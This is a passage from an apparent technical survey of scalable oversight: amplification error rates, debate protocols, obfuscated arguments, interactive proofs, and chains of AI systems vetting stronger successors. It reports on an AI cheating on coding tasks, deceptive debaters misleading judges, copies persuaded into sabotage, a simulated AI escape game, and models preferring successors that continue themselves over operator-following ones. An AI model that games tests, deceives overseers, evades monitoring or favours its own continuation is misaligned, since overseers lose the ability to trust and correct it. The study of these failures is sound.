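This is an improvement only if ε is below 1/300, or about 0.33 percent.

| Failure rate at the start | Limit after one cycle | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.0027% | 0.00002% |
| 0.3% | 0.27% | 0.22% | 0.14% |
| 0.4% | 0.48% | 0.69% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 3% | 27% | no information |

Voting earlier helps. If three copies of the model vote on each of the ten subquestions, each answer fails with probability at most 3ε² and the whole system with probability at most 30ε². The threshold is then 1/30. Christiano's early code voted in this order, which requires ten discussions per question instead of one.

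The table leaves out errors from distillation. If each round of training adds a failure rate of δ, the limit after a cycle is 300ε² + δ, and it can settle at a stable level only if δ is at most 1/1,200, or about 0.083 percent. With δ = 0.05 percent, a system that starts without errors settles at about 0.06 percent. With δ = 0.1 percent, the limit is still 0.35 percent after ten cycles, but it passes 100 percent in the fifteenth. Ten good results in a row would therefore be weak evidence that the next five cycles will be safe.

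### Why real votes may do worse

Christiano gave several reasons why a vote among AI systems may not square the error. Many questions have more than one acceptable answer, so good copies may not agree. If they also can't recognize each other's good answers, the vote can't single out a bad one, as with the one dangerous action among 100 in the previous section.

The copies may also differ in ability. If a bad copy is much more capable than the other two, it may persuade them to choose an answer with a flaw they can't detect. One bad copy may then decide the vote. The chance that at least one of the three is bad can be almost 3ε, so the vote could be less reliable than a single copy.

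Plans with several steps cause another problem. Three good copies may each have a sensible plan, but their first vote commits the group to one plan. If the copy that made it fails later, the others may not know how to continue it. Christiano concluded that the copies would need to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue.

Discussion also leaves each copy less time to work on the question, so voting reduces capability. Suppose amplification raises capability by 5 units and multiplies the failure rate by 10, while each round of voting halves the failure rate and lowers capability by 1 unit. Canceling the extra failures takes about 3.3 rounds of voting on average, which leaves a net gain of 1.7 units per cycle. If each round of voting lowers capability by 2 units instead, each cycle reduces capability by 1.6 units.

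Rare failures do less damage if the amplified system rewards a model's answers instead of supplying answers for the model to copy. If 1 percent of its judgments are wrong, and rewards range from 0 to 1, the average reward for an action changes by at most 0.01. A model that maximizes average reward would still avoid a very bad action, provided the wrong judgments are spread evenly over the cases the model faces.

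### Questions that mislead every copy

Voting helps only on questions where most copies behave well. Similarly, it helped with the puzzle moves in the previous section only where the model favored the right move. Christiano gives the example of a clever argument that persuades a copy to sabotage the group. If ten copies see the same argument, it persuades all ten, so a vote among them doesn't prevent the sabotage.

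Christiano calls such an input an attack, and the attempt to build a group that is harder to attack than its members security amplification. The idea is that an effective attack has to be fairly complex, so the group splits every question into pieces too simple to contain one. For this to work, Christiano needs:

- a procedure for splitting questions
- a suitable measure of complexity
- an argument that every question above some basic level splits into strictly simpler pieces
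- an argument that all questions below that level are safe
- an argument that the group is corrigible if all its members are

Christiano's tentative measure of complexity uses a random process that produces questions. If the process produces question Q with probability µ(Q), the complexity of Q is −log₂ µ(Q), so a question that comes up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits. Half the time, the process produces another question first and then picks one of its subquestions. This makes a subquestion relatively likely, and therefore relatively simple, if it can come from many different questions, as "When did this happen?" could from many questions about history.

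Suppose each question has 16 subquestions, and a particular subquestion can come from 64 different questions, each with a complexity of 40 bits. The process reaches the subquestion by this route with probability at least 64 × 2⁻⁴⁰ × 1/16 × 1/2, or 2⁻³⁹. Its complexity is therefore at most 39 bits, one less than the original question's. If only 16 questions could lead to it, the same calculation would give a limit of 41 bits, which wouldn't show that the subquestion is less complex. In general, the argument works if it is hard to guess the original question from the subquestion.

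With this measure, splitting must eventually end if every piece is strictly simpler than the question it came from. At most 2ᵏ questions have a complexity of k bits or less, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so only finitely many questions are simpler than any given one.

Christiano proposed searching for attacks to show that the simplest questions are safe, and estimated that ten people could produce about two million questions a year. If they looked for attacks, they might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as by random sampling, so testing the equivalent of 100 million random questions seemed feasible. A random sample of that size would have about a 95 percent chance of including any particular 25-bit question. Christiano felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ questions without an attack and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰.

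### What small pieces leave out

*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* converts the range of 10⁸ to 10³⁰ possible inputs into the amount of information an overseer could receive at once, which is about 10 to 38 words of ordinary English or 6 to 24 pixels of a simple gray image. The limit applies to answers from other copies as well as to the original question, since either could contain an attack. With so few possible inputs, a table of prepared responses could in principle replace the person.

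People often can't explain how they do a task, which means they can't split it into smaller ones. A translator may know how a whole sentence should sound without being able to state the rules. Christiano accepted that translation would get worse if no copy ever read the whole sentence, and that the system might eventually have no knowledge of French. It would instead have to learn to use dictionaries and human translators safely.

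In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai argued that the same loss would affect corrigibility. An overseer who learned only from small pieces would take language too literally and lack the common sense to judge what a user wants. This objection won half of the $10,000 that Christiano had offered in 2018 for the best evidence that the approach was doomed. The announcement, *Prize for probable problems*, had already listed a related danger, that some important parts of thinking might be too big to learn safely from a person and also impossible to split safely.

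Other tasks depend on ideas that no copy has time to learn. *Capability amplification* considers a group that must write a very good textbook on general relativity, although each member works for only one day and has never encountered calculus. Perhaps no member can understand the theory in a day, so the understanding would have to be spread across many people who still write correct sentences about it. Christiano wrote that this "sounds like a hard problem". Yudkowsky gave the similar example of inventing an advanced optimization method, and doubted that such a group could do it without blindly following a program that no member understood.

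Christiano expected that people would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions we face, even if each person had little time. He proposed settling the disagreement with experiments on simple tasks. In an informal game, two players made competing claims about a picture and supported them with simpler and simpler claims, until the judge could check a single pixel. After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest player could win quite easily, and that amplification could therefore classify images without any copy seeing a whole one. The game is some evidence about pictures, but it doesn't show that a group can develop a concept that none of its members understands.

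### Harmless pieces, harmful whole

The whole may be unsafe even if every piece is safe. Eric Langlois won $3,000 of the prize money for pointing out that a system flexible enough to answer general questions can probably run arbitrary programs. An attacker could disguise a program as a question, and the group would execute it one harmless-looking instruction at a time. William Saunders added that limiting what each copy sees could make such an attack harder to notice.

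Yudkowsky argued that a system can be misaligned even if every part of it is aligned. In his example, good people operate the parts of a computer without knowing what it computes, so their goodness has no effect on what the computer does. The amplification condition therefore needs further assumptions.

A group can also do harm without an attacker. Christiano gives the example of splitting "What should I do for this user?" into "What does the user want?" and "Which action is best according to those values?" Suppose the first copy answers honestly and accurately, except that it leaves out privacy. The second copy, also answering honestly, then searches a million possible actions for the one that scores highest by that answer, and may choose one that gives up all of the user's privacy for a tiny benefit elsewhere.

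Christiano agreed that well-behaved agents can form a badly behaved group. The plan was to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization and combine them in ways that don't introduce any. The person who splits the questions would therefore need to know which kinds of optimization are dangerous. Christiano called this an important open theoretical problem. Without a solution, the amplification condition remains an assumption.

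### Distortions left by training

If A′ imitated Amp(A) perfectly, the distillation condition would hold automatically. Yudkowsky considered this an advantage over training a model to maximize human approval, but doubted that anyone could achieve perfect imitation. When imitation is imperfect, the kind of error matters more than its size. A slightly less intelligent copy of a good person may still be good, but a copy that tests can't distinguish from the person could differ in any way those tests don't detect.

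Yudkowsky imagined a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also uses the computer's memory to send phone signals. It's easy to test whether the program solves the puzzle, but much harder to test whether it does nothing else. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't a realistic solution and relied instead on a more capable overseer that could examine how the model reached its answers.

Yudkowsky also expected gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, to leave small distortions, which he called "squiggles". A model might do what its trainers intended on nearly every input but fail on rare ones that look ordinary. A powerful system would tend to find those inputs, because its search for good results leads it into unusual situations. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* similarly argues that including acceptable behavior in the training objective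 guarantees only good average behavior, and only while the inputs come from the same distribution as in training.

Christiano's answer was to keep training the model on the unusual inputs that the system produces. This works if failures during training are harmless enough to correct, but a single catastrophic failure could disable the process that corrects it. So the model would have to avoid catastrophic failures on every input. Christiano hoped this would be easier than exact imitation, because a model can stay well away from anything irreversible even if it makes many ordinary mistakes.

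Yudkowsky's prediction about distortions has held up well so far. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), even superhuman game-playing systems such as AlphaZero are highly vulnerable to inputs designed to make them fail. AlphaZero is relevant because it learned through a cycle much like amplification and distillation, with the rules of the game as an outside check. But these failures were lost games, and a system can lose games while still avoiding the much smaller set of catastrophic actions that concerned Christiano.

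*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* describes a more direct test of the kind of training that Christiano's answer requires. The researchers trained a classifier to filter out text in which someone gets injured. They built a tool that helped people find examples the classifier missed, then added such examples to the training data. This process can remove the failures that people find, but the distillation condition also covers undiscovered failures.

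## Recursive debate and other proofs checked in pieces

Iterated amplification splits a task among copies of a model and uses all their answers. In other proposals, an AI system presents a long argument, and a person or a weaker system checks only a small piece of it. Whether a successful check supports the conclusion depends on how likely an error is to appear in that piece.

Suppose an argument has T steps and exactly one is wrong. Checking one step at random finds the error with probability 1/T. With 1,024 steps, that probability is about 0.1 percent, and a checker who wants a 95 percent chance of finding the error must examine 973 of them.

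### Making one error show up almost everywhere

For calculations with a precise mathematical definition, complexity theorists avoid this problem by using polynomials. Two different polynomials in one variable, each of degree at most d, agree at no more than d points. So if the prover, the party making the claim, supplies a wrong polynomial, checking it at a random point will almost certainly reveal the error.

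The sumcheck protocol uses this fact to check the sum of a polynomial over every combination of 0s and 1s. For example, g(x, y) = x + 2xy has the four values 0, 0, 1 and 3, which sum to 4, but the prover might claim that the sum is 5.

1. The prover must give the sum over y as a polynomial in x. The correct one is 4x, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, and the verifier checks that they add up to 5. The prover therefore sends something else, such as 5x.
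2. The verifier picks a random number, say x = 7. The prover is now committed to the claim that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) is 35, when it is really 28.
3. The prover must give g(7, y) as a polynomial in y. The correct one is 7 + 14y, but the values at 0 and 1 must now add up to 35, so the prover sends 7 + 21y.
4. The verifier picks y = 3. The prover's polynomial gives 70, while g(7, 3) is 49, so the verifier rejects the claim.

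This is an induction whose preserved property is that the prover's current claim is false. Each round turns a false claim into another false claim about a smaller sum, unless a random number falls where the wrong and correct polynomials agree. After the last round, the verifier checks the remaining claim directly. With 20 variables, the original sum has about a million terms. If the degree in each variable is at most 3 and the verifier calculates modulo a prime near one billion, the union bound limits the chance of such an agreement in any round to about 60 (20 × 3) in a billion.

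Probabilistically checkable proofs apply the same idea to a written proof. Suppose E(t) is a polynomial that is 0 at each correct step t = 1, 2, …, T and nonzero at each wrong one. If every step is right, E(t) equals Q(t) × (t − 1)(t − 2)…(t − T) for some polynomial Q. The prover writes down the values of E and Q at many points, and the verifier tests the equation at a random one. If any step is wrong, no polynomial Q satisfies the equation, so the two sides disagree at almost every point. Further random tests check that the values come from polynomials of low degree and that E matches the claimed steps. According to the PCP theorem, any proof that a computer can check in polynomial time can be encoded so that reading a fixed number of bits exposes a false claim at least half the time, however long the proof is.

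### When the steps are human judgments

Sumcheck works because g is a formula, so it has a value at x = 7 even though the sum uses only 0 and 1. A step such as "this clause of the contract is fair" has no such formula. A person can judge the clauses, but not a random point between them. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, describe this as the main reason classical proofs with one prover don't carry over to AI oversight. They model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. No efficient proof system with one prover works for every calculation that consults an oracle, because the verifier has to check every answer when the result depends on all of them.

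They therefore study robust calculations, whose result stays the same if at most a share ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. A false result requires a larger share of wrong answers. With ε = 1 percent, 300 random checks find at least one wrong answer about 95 percent of the time. The verifier also has to confirm that the result follows from the listed answers. Because this is an ordinary calculation, the polynomial methods apply. Chen, Kalai and Xi argue that a result based on human judgment should be robust anyway, since people make mistakes, and that asking several people the same question could help.

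*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the verifier's work by saving the AI prover's state. The verifier asks about one place in the proof, restores the saved state, and asks about another. The prover can't adapt its second answer to the first question unless it has outside memory that the verifier hasn't also restored. In tests on calculations with up to 67 million oracle calls, the verifier needed a median of about 76 calls and had less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. So few checks are enough only if a false result makes about 30 percent of the answers wrong. In most chains of reasoning, far fewer wrong answers can produce a false result. The oracle in these tests was a small image classifier, not a person.

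### Letting an opponent choose what to check

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that a second AI system should look for the error. Suppose one debater claims to know the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps. It states the intermediate result after 512 steps, which splits the claim into two halves. If the original claim is false, at least one half is false too, and the opponent chooses a false half. After ten rounds, a single false step remains, and a human judge checks it.

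As in sumcheck, each false claim leads to a smaller false claim. In debate, the opponent's choice ensures this, so the steps can be human judgments and the calculation doesn't have to be robust. In a debate about a large change to a program, for example, the last disagreement might be about which version of a library the company uses. The judge can settle that without understanding the rest of the code.

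If the debaters have unlimited computing power, this kind of debate lets a judge with limited time decide any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, even if solving them takes exponentially long. Real AI systems have limited computing power, so the opponent may detect that an argument is wrong but be unable to locate the error.

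### Obfuscated arguments

Let N be the product of two very large secret primes. Both debaters can tell from a fast test that N is not prime. The dishonest debater nevertheless claims that N has no factors, splits the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into two intervals, and claims that neither contains a factor. One of these claims is false. An opponent who could always tell which one could factor N, but nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer. If N has 2,048 binary digits, finding the factor takes about 1,024 halvings, so an opponent who guesses each time succeeds in about one in 2¹⁰²⁴ debates.

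Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). A judge can't reject every argument whose opponent says it contains an error somewhere, because a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long, correct proof. In the factoring example, the two sides' arguments at least look different. But in debates between people about physics questions, the researchers could construct misleading arguments of this kind for every question they studied, and they saw no way to distinguish them from honest ones.

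The recipe starts with an answer that may be false. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50 percent chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim is true and supports the answer, then repeats the procedure for that claim. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has assumed so many false claims that the answer is easy to defend. Honest arguments were also long. Two had about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater.

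Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw if the argument were wrong, either because the argument is small or because it would take many flaws to make it wrong. A later version of debate requires the debaters to write out the whole argument, which prevents obfuscation but gives up the main advantage of splitting it.

### Prover-estimator debate

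In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) no longer require the opponent to find the error. In their protocol, as revised in July 2026, one system, the prover, splits claims into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives only the probability that each is true.

First, the prover answers a yes-or-no question and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws yes or no with that probability. If the draw matches the prover's answer, the prover receives 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of times the argument can be split and ρ measures how sensitive it is to errors. Each round then has five steps:

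1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, about right or too high.
2. The prover splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination with those probabilities and works out whether it would make the current claim true (1) or false (0). If the prover said "too low", it receives this number minus the estimator's earlier probability. If it said "too high", it receives the reverse, and if it said "about right", it receives nothing. With k splits left, the protocol divides the payment by ρᵏ.
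5. The prover chooses a subclaim for the next round.

When no splits are left, a person's judgment of the remaining claim replaces the random draw. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains in these rounds.

Suppose one step in a 1,024-step argument is wrong, but neither system can find it. The estimator can give the whole argument a probability of 0, each half 1/2, each quarter 3/4, and so on up to 1,023/1,024 for each step. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover's average gain in each round is 0. It gains nothing from the human check either, because the step it chooses is right 1,023 times in 1,024, as the estimator predicted. The initial draw always contradicts the prover's false answer, so the prover earns 0 on average. If the argument is right and the estimator says so, the prover earns 1/2,048.

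### How stability limits the estimator's lies

An estimator could also lie about a correct argument. The protocol relies on ρ-stability to prevent this. A split into subclaims is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the answer to the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The subclaims' errors may depend on one another.

When two halves are both required, the union bound gives ρ = 2. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works according to two thirds of all studies. To change the majority, a quarter of the favorable studies must be wrong, so ρ is 4, regardless of the number of studies. The definition gives these values for some small splits of a true claim whose subclaims are all true:

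| What makes the claim true | ρ | Reward for a right answer after ten levels |
|---|---|---|
| All of three subclaims | 3 | 1/177,147 |
| Both of two subclaims | 2 | 1/2,048 |
| At least two of three subclaims | 1.5 | about 1/86 |
| At least one of three subclaims | 1 | 1 |

The reward must be so small because each split can shrink the estimator's error by up to a factor of ρ, and the payments grow by the same factor. Suppose that all 1,024 steps are right but the estimator gives the whole argument a probability of 0.9. This saves it 0.1/2,048 in the initial draw. To remain consistent, it must understate the probability of one of the two halves by at least 0.05, then of one quarter by at least 0.025, and so on. An honest prover follows the largest error at each split. After ten rounds, the error may be only 0.1/1,024, but the payments have grown by a factor of 1,024, so the estimator loses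 0.1/1,024 in the human check, twice what it saved.

The protocol's main theorem has two parts:

- Completeness: suppose that the prover's model knows the answers to the question and all its subclaims in at least a share 1 − γ of cases, and that the splits are ρ-stable in at least the same share. Then some strategy earns the prover an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on at least a share 1 − 2γ of questions, whatever the estimator does.
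- Soundness: for every prover strategy and every η above 0, some estimator limits the prover's average reward to (the share of questions it answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how that version defined stability.

### The price of depth

For the 1,024-step argument, a prover that is always right can earn 1/2,048, while the soundness theorem limits one that is always wrong to η. Training can distinguish between them only if η is well below 1/2,048. The estimator in the proof may need on the order of

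q × 2³ᵠ × n × d²/η²

calls to the prover's models, where n is the length of the question. According to a related theorem about training, an η of about one millionth is enough to keep the prover's error rate below 1 percent here. With q = 2 and d = 10, the formula then gives about 10¹⁶, before multiplying by n and an unknown constant. A practical estimator might need far fewer calls, but a person could simply check all 1,024 steps. The protocol saves work only when ρ is much smaller than q. The formula also limits q, since with ten subclaims the factor 2³ᵠ is already about a billion.

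The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not how training could find one. It constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting any probabilities that the prover can distinguish from the truth, which requires knowing the true answers. Training would have to find a similar estimator without those answers. In comments on the summary *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving added that the prover and estimator need similar knowledge and abilities. A much stronger prover may detect errors that the estimator can't account for.

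### Why stability affects usefulness but not safety

The soundness theorem doesn't assume stability. Even if the prover splits a question into subclaims that nobody can answer, some estimator can still keep wrong answers from gaining reward on average. But without stability, an honest prover may not earn its reward even when it knows the right answer, so the protocol can't reliably teach a model to give that answer.

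Elizabeth Barnes pointed out in the same discussion that one can always get this kind of safety by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was accepting the honest arguments too, and Barnes didn't think the new protocol solved the original examples. A mathematical proof that needs every step still takes a lot of work to verify this way, as the calculation for 1,024 steps shows.

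Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest making arguments more stable by voting on several independent pieces of evidence for each claim. But the protocol doesn't check whether the evidence is independent, and if it isn't, safety is at risk as well. Irving also explained why the prover must know the answers to all the subclaims. Without this requirement, a polynomial encoding like the one in sumcheck would provide plenty of independent evidence for any problem, although the prover might be unable to compute it.

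In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the 2025 version of the protocol, using questions about long passages of text. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 60 percent, the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero, and the prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou don't consider this a refutation of the theory. The models were small, the debates were short, and the experiment didn't include deliberately obfuscated arguments.

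### One person questioning one model

A person who uses a language model usually has no second system to argue against it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyze when the person can still rely on the model's claim after asking it questions. Their theorems take three numbers as given:

- q: the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, whatever the model answers
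- c: the lowest chance that the person performs a check correctly, whatever has happened so far
- a: the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate answer when the claim is true

The person starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by 1 − c(1 − q) after each passed check. They reject the claim at the first failed check and accept it when the score reaches 1/δ. If the claim is false, the expected score never rises, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever accepting it is at most δ. If the claim is true and acceptance takes n checks, the person accepts it with probability at least (ac)ⁿ.

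One of their examples is a conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. If a schedule breaks one requirement, a random check lands on it 1 percent of the time, so q is 99 percent. If the person performs 90 percent of checks correctly and δ is 5 percent, the schedule must pass 332 checks to be accepted. Even with a perfect model, the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule is 0.9³³², less than one in a quadrillion. Checking every requirement twice would take only 200 checks and miss a conflict at most 1 percent of the time.

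Random checks work much better for a claim such as AB = C, where A, B and C are large matrices (tables of numbers). The person picks a random list x of 0s and 1s and compares A(Bx) with Cx. If the claim is false, the two results differ at least half the time, so q is 1/2. With assumed values for human reliability, Zhang and colleagues calculate that five such checks accept a wrong product at most 3.3 percent of the time, compared with 6.2 percent for a person who multiplies directly.

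They haven't yet tested the method with people. In simulations, one language model defended an answer while another questioned it. The table shows how often the second model accepted the first model's initial answer without any change, on two sets of difficult questions:

| Questions | Defender and questioner | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 67% |
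| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 4% | 54% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 73% |

The questioning models chose their own challenges, and their values of q and c were unknown, so the theorems don't apply to these results. On the harder questions, Haiku 4.5 accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.6 to defend a wrong answer on GPQA Diamond, Haiku 4.5 accepted it in 6 percent of runs. The rate was 9 percent when they also told Sonnet 4.6 that it was facing a smaller model.

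## AI systems that vet stronger successors

In a debate, the judge stays weak while the systems it judges get stronger. A chain of successors is meant to make the judge stronger too. People build an AI system they can trust. That system builds and tests a slightly more capable one, which does the same for the next. Iterated amplification is one way to build such a chain, but the argument also applies to other training methods.

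### The argument and its base case

A 2025 essay, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, makes this argument in reply to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to the essay, they argue that nobody can predict what AI systems will do once they have far more power than they had in training. The essay replies that each system only has to align a slightly more capable successor (make it act as people intend), never a vastly smarter one. It adds that more capable overseers can also put more work into checking.

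As an induction, the argument needs two claims:

- Base case: people can build a first system that is trustworthy and able to do alignment research.
- Step condition: a trustworthy system approves only trustworthy successors.

The essay offers a demanding and a modest version of the base case. In the demanding version, the first system would not abuse unlimited power. In the modest one, the system only has to follow instructions reliably on research tasks that would take an expert about 12 months. Developers then ask it to build a system they can trust with 24-month tasks, and later with tasks in other fields.

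The evidence for the base case is that training models to follow instructions generalizes well. For instance, models that learned to do so on English questions also did so in programming and in other languages. One reader objected that the essay assumes what it needs to prove, since Anthropic's model Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. Automatic tests can catch some such cheating, but it is much harder to tell whether a piece of alignment research makes the next system safer or helps it evade oversight. The induction has no valid start if early systems secretly work against their developers, and the essay leaves open whether they will.

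This step is difficult because building a trustworthy system for 24-month tasks must itself be a 12-month task. The essay suggests that many 12-month systems could jointly judge one 24-month system. They could also test it on questions whose answers they know but it doesn't, such as old forecasting questions. These tests would show whether its forecasts are right, but not how it behaves on tasks without an answer key.

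The chain might at least be short. Ten doublings of task length are enough to get from one-year tasks to thousand-year tasks. If each step has a 98 percent chance of success regardless of how earlier steps went, the chance that all ten succeed is about 82 percent.

### Good behavior that depends on weakness

In *Disagreement with Paul* (Armstrong, 2018), AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong had raised a more basic problem with the induction step. A system may behave well only because it lacks power or hasn't thought of certain options. For example, an assistant without access to any bank account never steals money. If its successor has access, the assistant's clean record is no evidence about what the successor will do. "Behaves well" can therefore be true of the first system without ensuring that it is true of the next, as the induction step requires.

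Paul Christiano, whose proposal Armstrong was criticizing, confirmed that "alignment" had to mean more than taking no unaligned actions. An aligned system must also judge stronger systems in a way that preserves alignment, preserves the preservation of alignment, and so on.

A system is 0-safe if it behaves well, 1-safe if it behaves well and approves only 0-safe successors, 2-safe if it behaves well and approves only 1-safe successors, and so on. If a system is 2-safe, it and the next two generations behave well. Christiano's definition requires a system to be k-safe for every k. Any successor that such a system approves is also k-safe for every k, so the step condition holds automatically.

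The difficulty has moved to the base case. A system meets the definition exactly when no chain of approvals starting with it ever leads to a badly behaved system, which is what the induction was supposed to prove. In the example of the counter, we repaired "not 7" in the same way, but were done after also excluding 5, 3 and 1. Here, each further level concerns systems that don't exist yet. A useful proof needs a simpler property that people can check and that implies all the levels, as "even" did for the counter. One candidate is a formal proof that the successor is safe.

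Armstrong agreed that the stronger definition makes the induction valid, but found it far less intuitive. He expected one of four outcomes for any definition of alignment:

- Systems don't pass the property on to their successors.
- They do, but the property already contains everything people want from an AI system's goals, so the induction adds nothing.
- They do, but the property is too narrow to make a system's goals safe.
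- They do, and the final goals are safe, but only one or two steps of the induction are needed.

Armstrong thought the first three were more likely. As an example of the fourth, he imagined goals that would be safe once a few specific problems were solved. A few generations of more intelligent systems, under tight constraints, could solve those problems.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that this intuition fits systems that each maximize some simple measure of value, and that either have the right measure from the start or cause harm. But early systems in a chain could try to help people while uncertain how best to do so, and therefore ask for feedback and defer to people. Many generations might pass before any system learned enough to act on its own view of what is best. Shah had no strong view of what would happen, but found it plausible that the induction would work and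 matter.

### How many steps to take

A comment below Armstrong's post describes a trade-off between the size and number of steps. If a step is large, a system may be too weak to assess its much stronger successor, but smaller steps mean more steps and so more chances to fail. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calculates the best number of steps.

They treat each step as a game between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to defeat the oversight. Both have Elo ratings, as chess players do. If the stronger system's rating in the game is D points above the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

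p = 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)).

This is 50 percent for equal ratings and about 9 percent for D = 400. Each model also has a general rating for its overall ability. Engels and colleagues assume that a model's rating in the game is flat while the model is too weak to play, then rises in a straight line with its general rating, and levels off when extra ability no longer helps. The slope can differ between roles.

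In nested oversight, the first overseer checks a slightly stronger system, which becomes the next overseer, and so on up to the target. The overseer must win every game, so the chance of success after n steps is the product

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

In one of their examples, both slopes are 1. The target is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability and 300 points above it in the game. The overseer's role is therefore easier, since against a system of its own general ability the overseer would have an advantage of 200 points. With n equal steps, the stronger system's lead in each game is 500/n − 200, which gives these results:

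| Steps | Stronger system's lead | Overseer wins each game | Overseer wins every game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | −33 | 55% | 16% |
| 5 | −100 | 64% | 11% |
| 10 | −150 | 70% | 3% |

Two steps are best, but barely better than one. However small the steps, the overseer loses at least 24 percent of the games, because that is its failure rate against a system no stronger than itself. So even if each successor is only slightly more capable, as the 2025 essay says, the overseer must be very reliable against systems at its own level. To reduce the 24 percent to 1 percent, it would need an advantage of about 800 points instead of 200. Three steps would then succeed 93 percent of the time. If the slopes are 1 and the overseer has no advantage, a single step is best.

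To estimate real values, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a game about finding hidden faults in programs, and a simulated attempt by an AI system to escape from a company. They fitted lines to the ratings and calculated the success rate for the best number of steps. For a target 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the rate was 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for hidden faults and 9.4 percent for the simulated escape. A debate judge who guesses is right half the time, so the debate figure is barely better than chance.

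The researchers measured only single steps and multiplied those chances to estimate the chance for a whole chain. This method is accurate only if the steps are independent, so the true chance could be higher or lower. The estimates also depend on the fitted lines continuing for stronger models.

The researchers instructed ordinary models to play the adversaries, and the formula treats every new system as an adversary. If each new system instead had an independent 10 percent chance of being an adversary, and the overseer always succeeded when it wasn't, two steps in the example would succeed 89 percent of the time instead of 18 percent. The games can't measure how often a successor would really work against its overseer.

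### Successors that correct inherited flaws

The product formula assumes that every failure is permanent. But alignment may come in degrees, and a nearly aligned system may repair small flaws when it builds its successor. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* uses the term "basin of attraction" for the set of starting points from which this process leads to full alignment.

Let e(n) measure how far the goals of system n are from what people would want if they were fully informed. The hope is that

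e(n + 1) ≤ ρe(n) + ε

with an error factor ρ below 1, where ε is the largest new error that one step can introduce. For example, if ρ = 0.8 and ε = 0.02, the error eventually falls to about 0.1 or less.

This holds only inside the basin. Suppose that systems with an error above 0.3 no longer care about correction. A chain that starts at 0.3 stays in the basin only if 0.8 × 0.3 + ε is at most 0.3, so ε can be at most 0.06. If ε is 0.07, even a chain that starts with perfect alignment can leave the basin after nine steps.

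The essay lists three requirements for convergence:

- The system must be willing to change its own goals, and must stay willing through repeated changes.
- The changes must aim at what people want, so the system must already care about that.
- The changes must make progress overall without leaving the basin on the way, which requires the system and its human colleagues to succeed at a large research project.

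The first requirement is unusual because a system that judges a proposed change by its current goals will always reject it. The system instead has to treat those goals as a possibly mistaken version of something else.

Even a willing system can repair only the flaws it recognizes. Suppose the first system has a recognizable error of 0.1, which each generation halves, and a hidden error of 0.02, which each generation increases by 20 percent. The total falls from 0.12 to about 0.05 over the first three generations, which looks like convergence. After ten generations it is back to about 0.12, nearly all of it hidden. A related objection in the replies to the 2025 essay is that training rewards what evaluators can observe, so it may favor safety arguments that merely look convincing.

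Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open-weight models on short statements about what "I" refers to when the model uses it. The statements expressed no preferences or intentions. Each model then chose, in a hypothetical scenario, whether its more capable successor would be a continuation of itself, an independent system that puts the old model's instructions first, or an independent system that follows the human operator.

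| What "I" refers to | Continuation | Old model first | Follows operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| no special training | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| the model's weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| the running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| the model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| the model's goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| the model's preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

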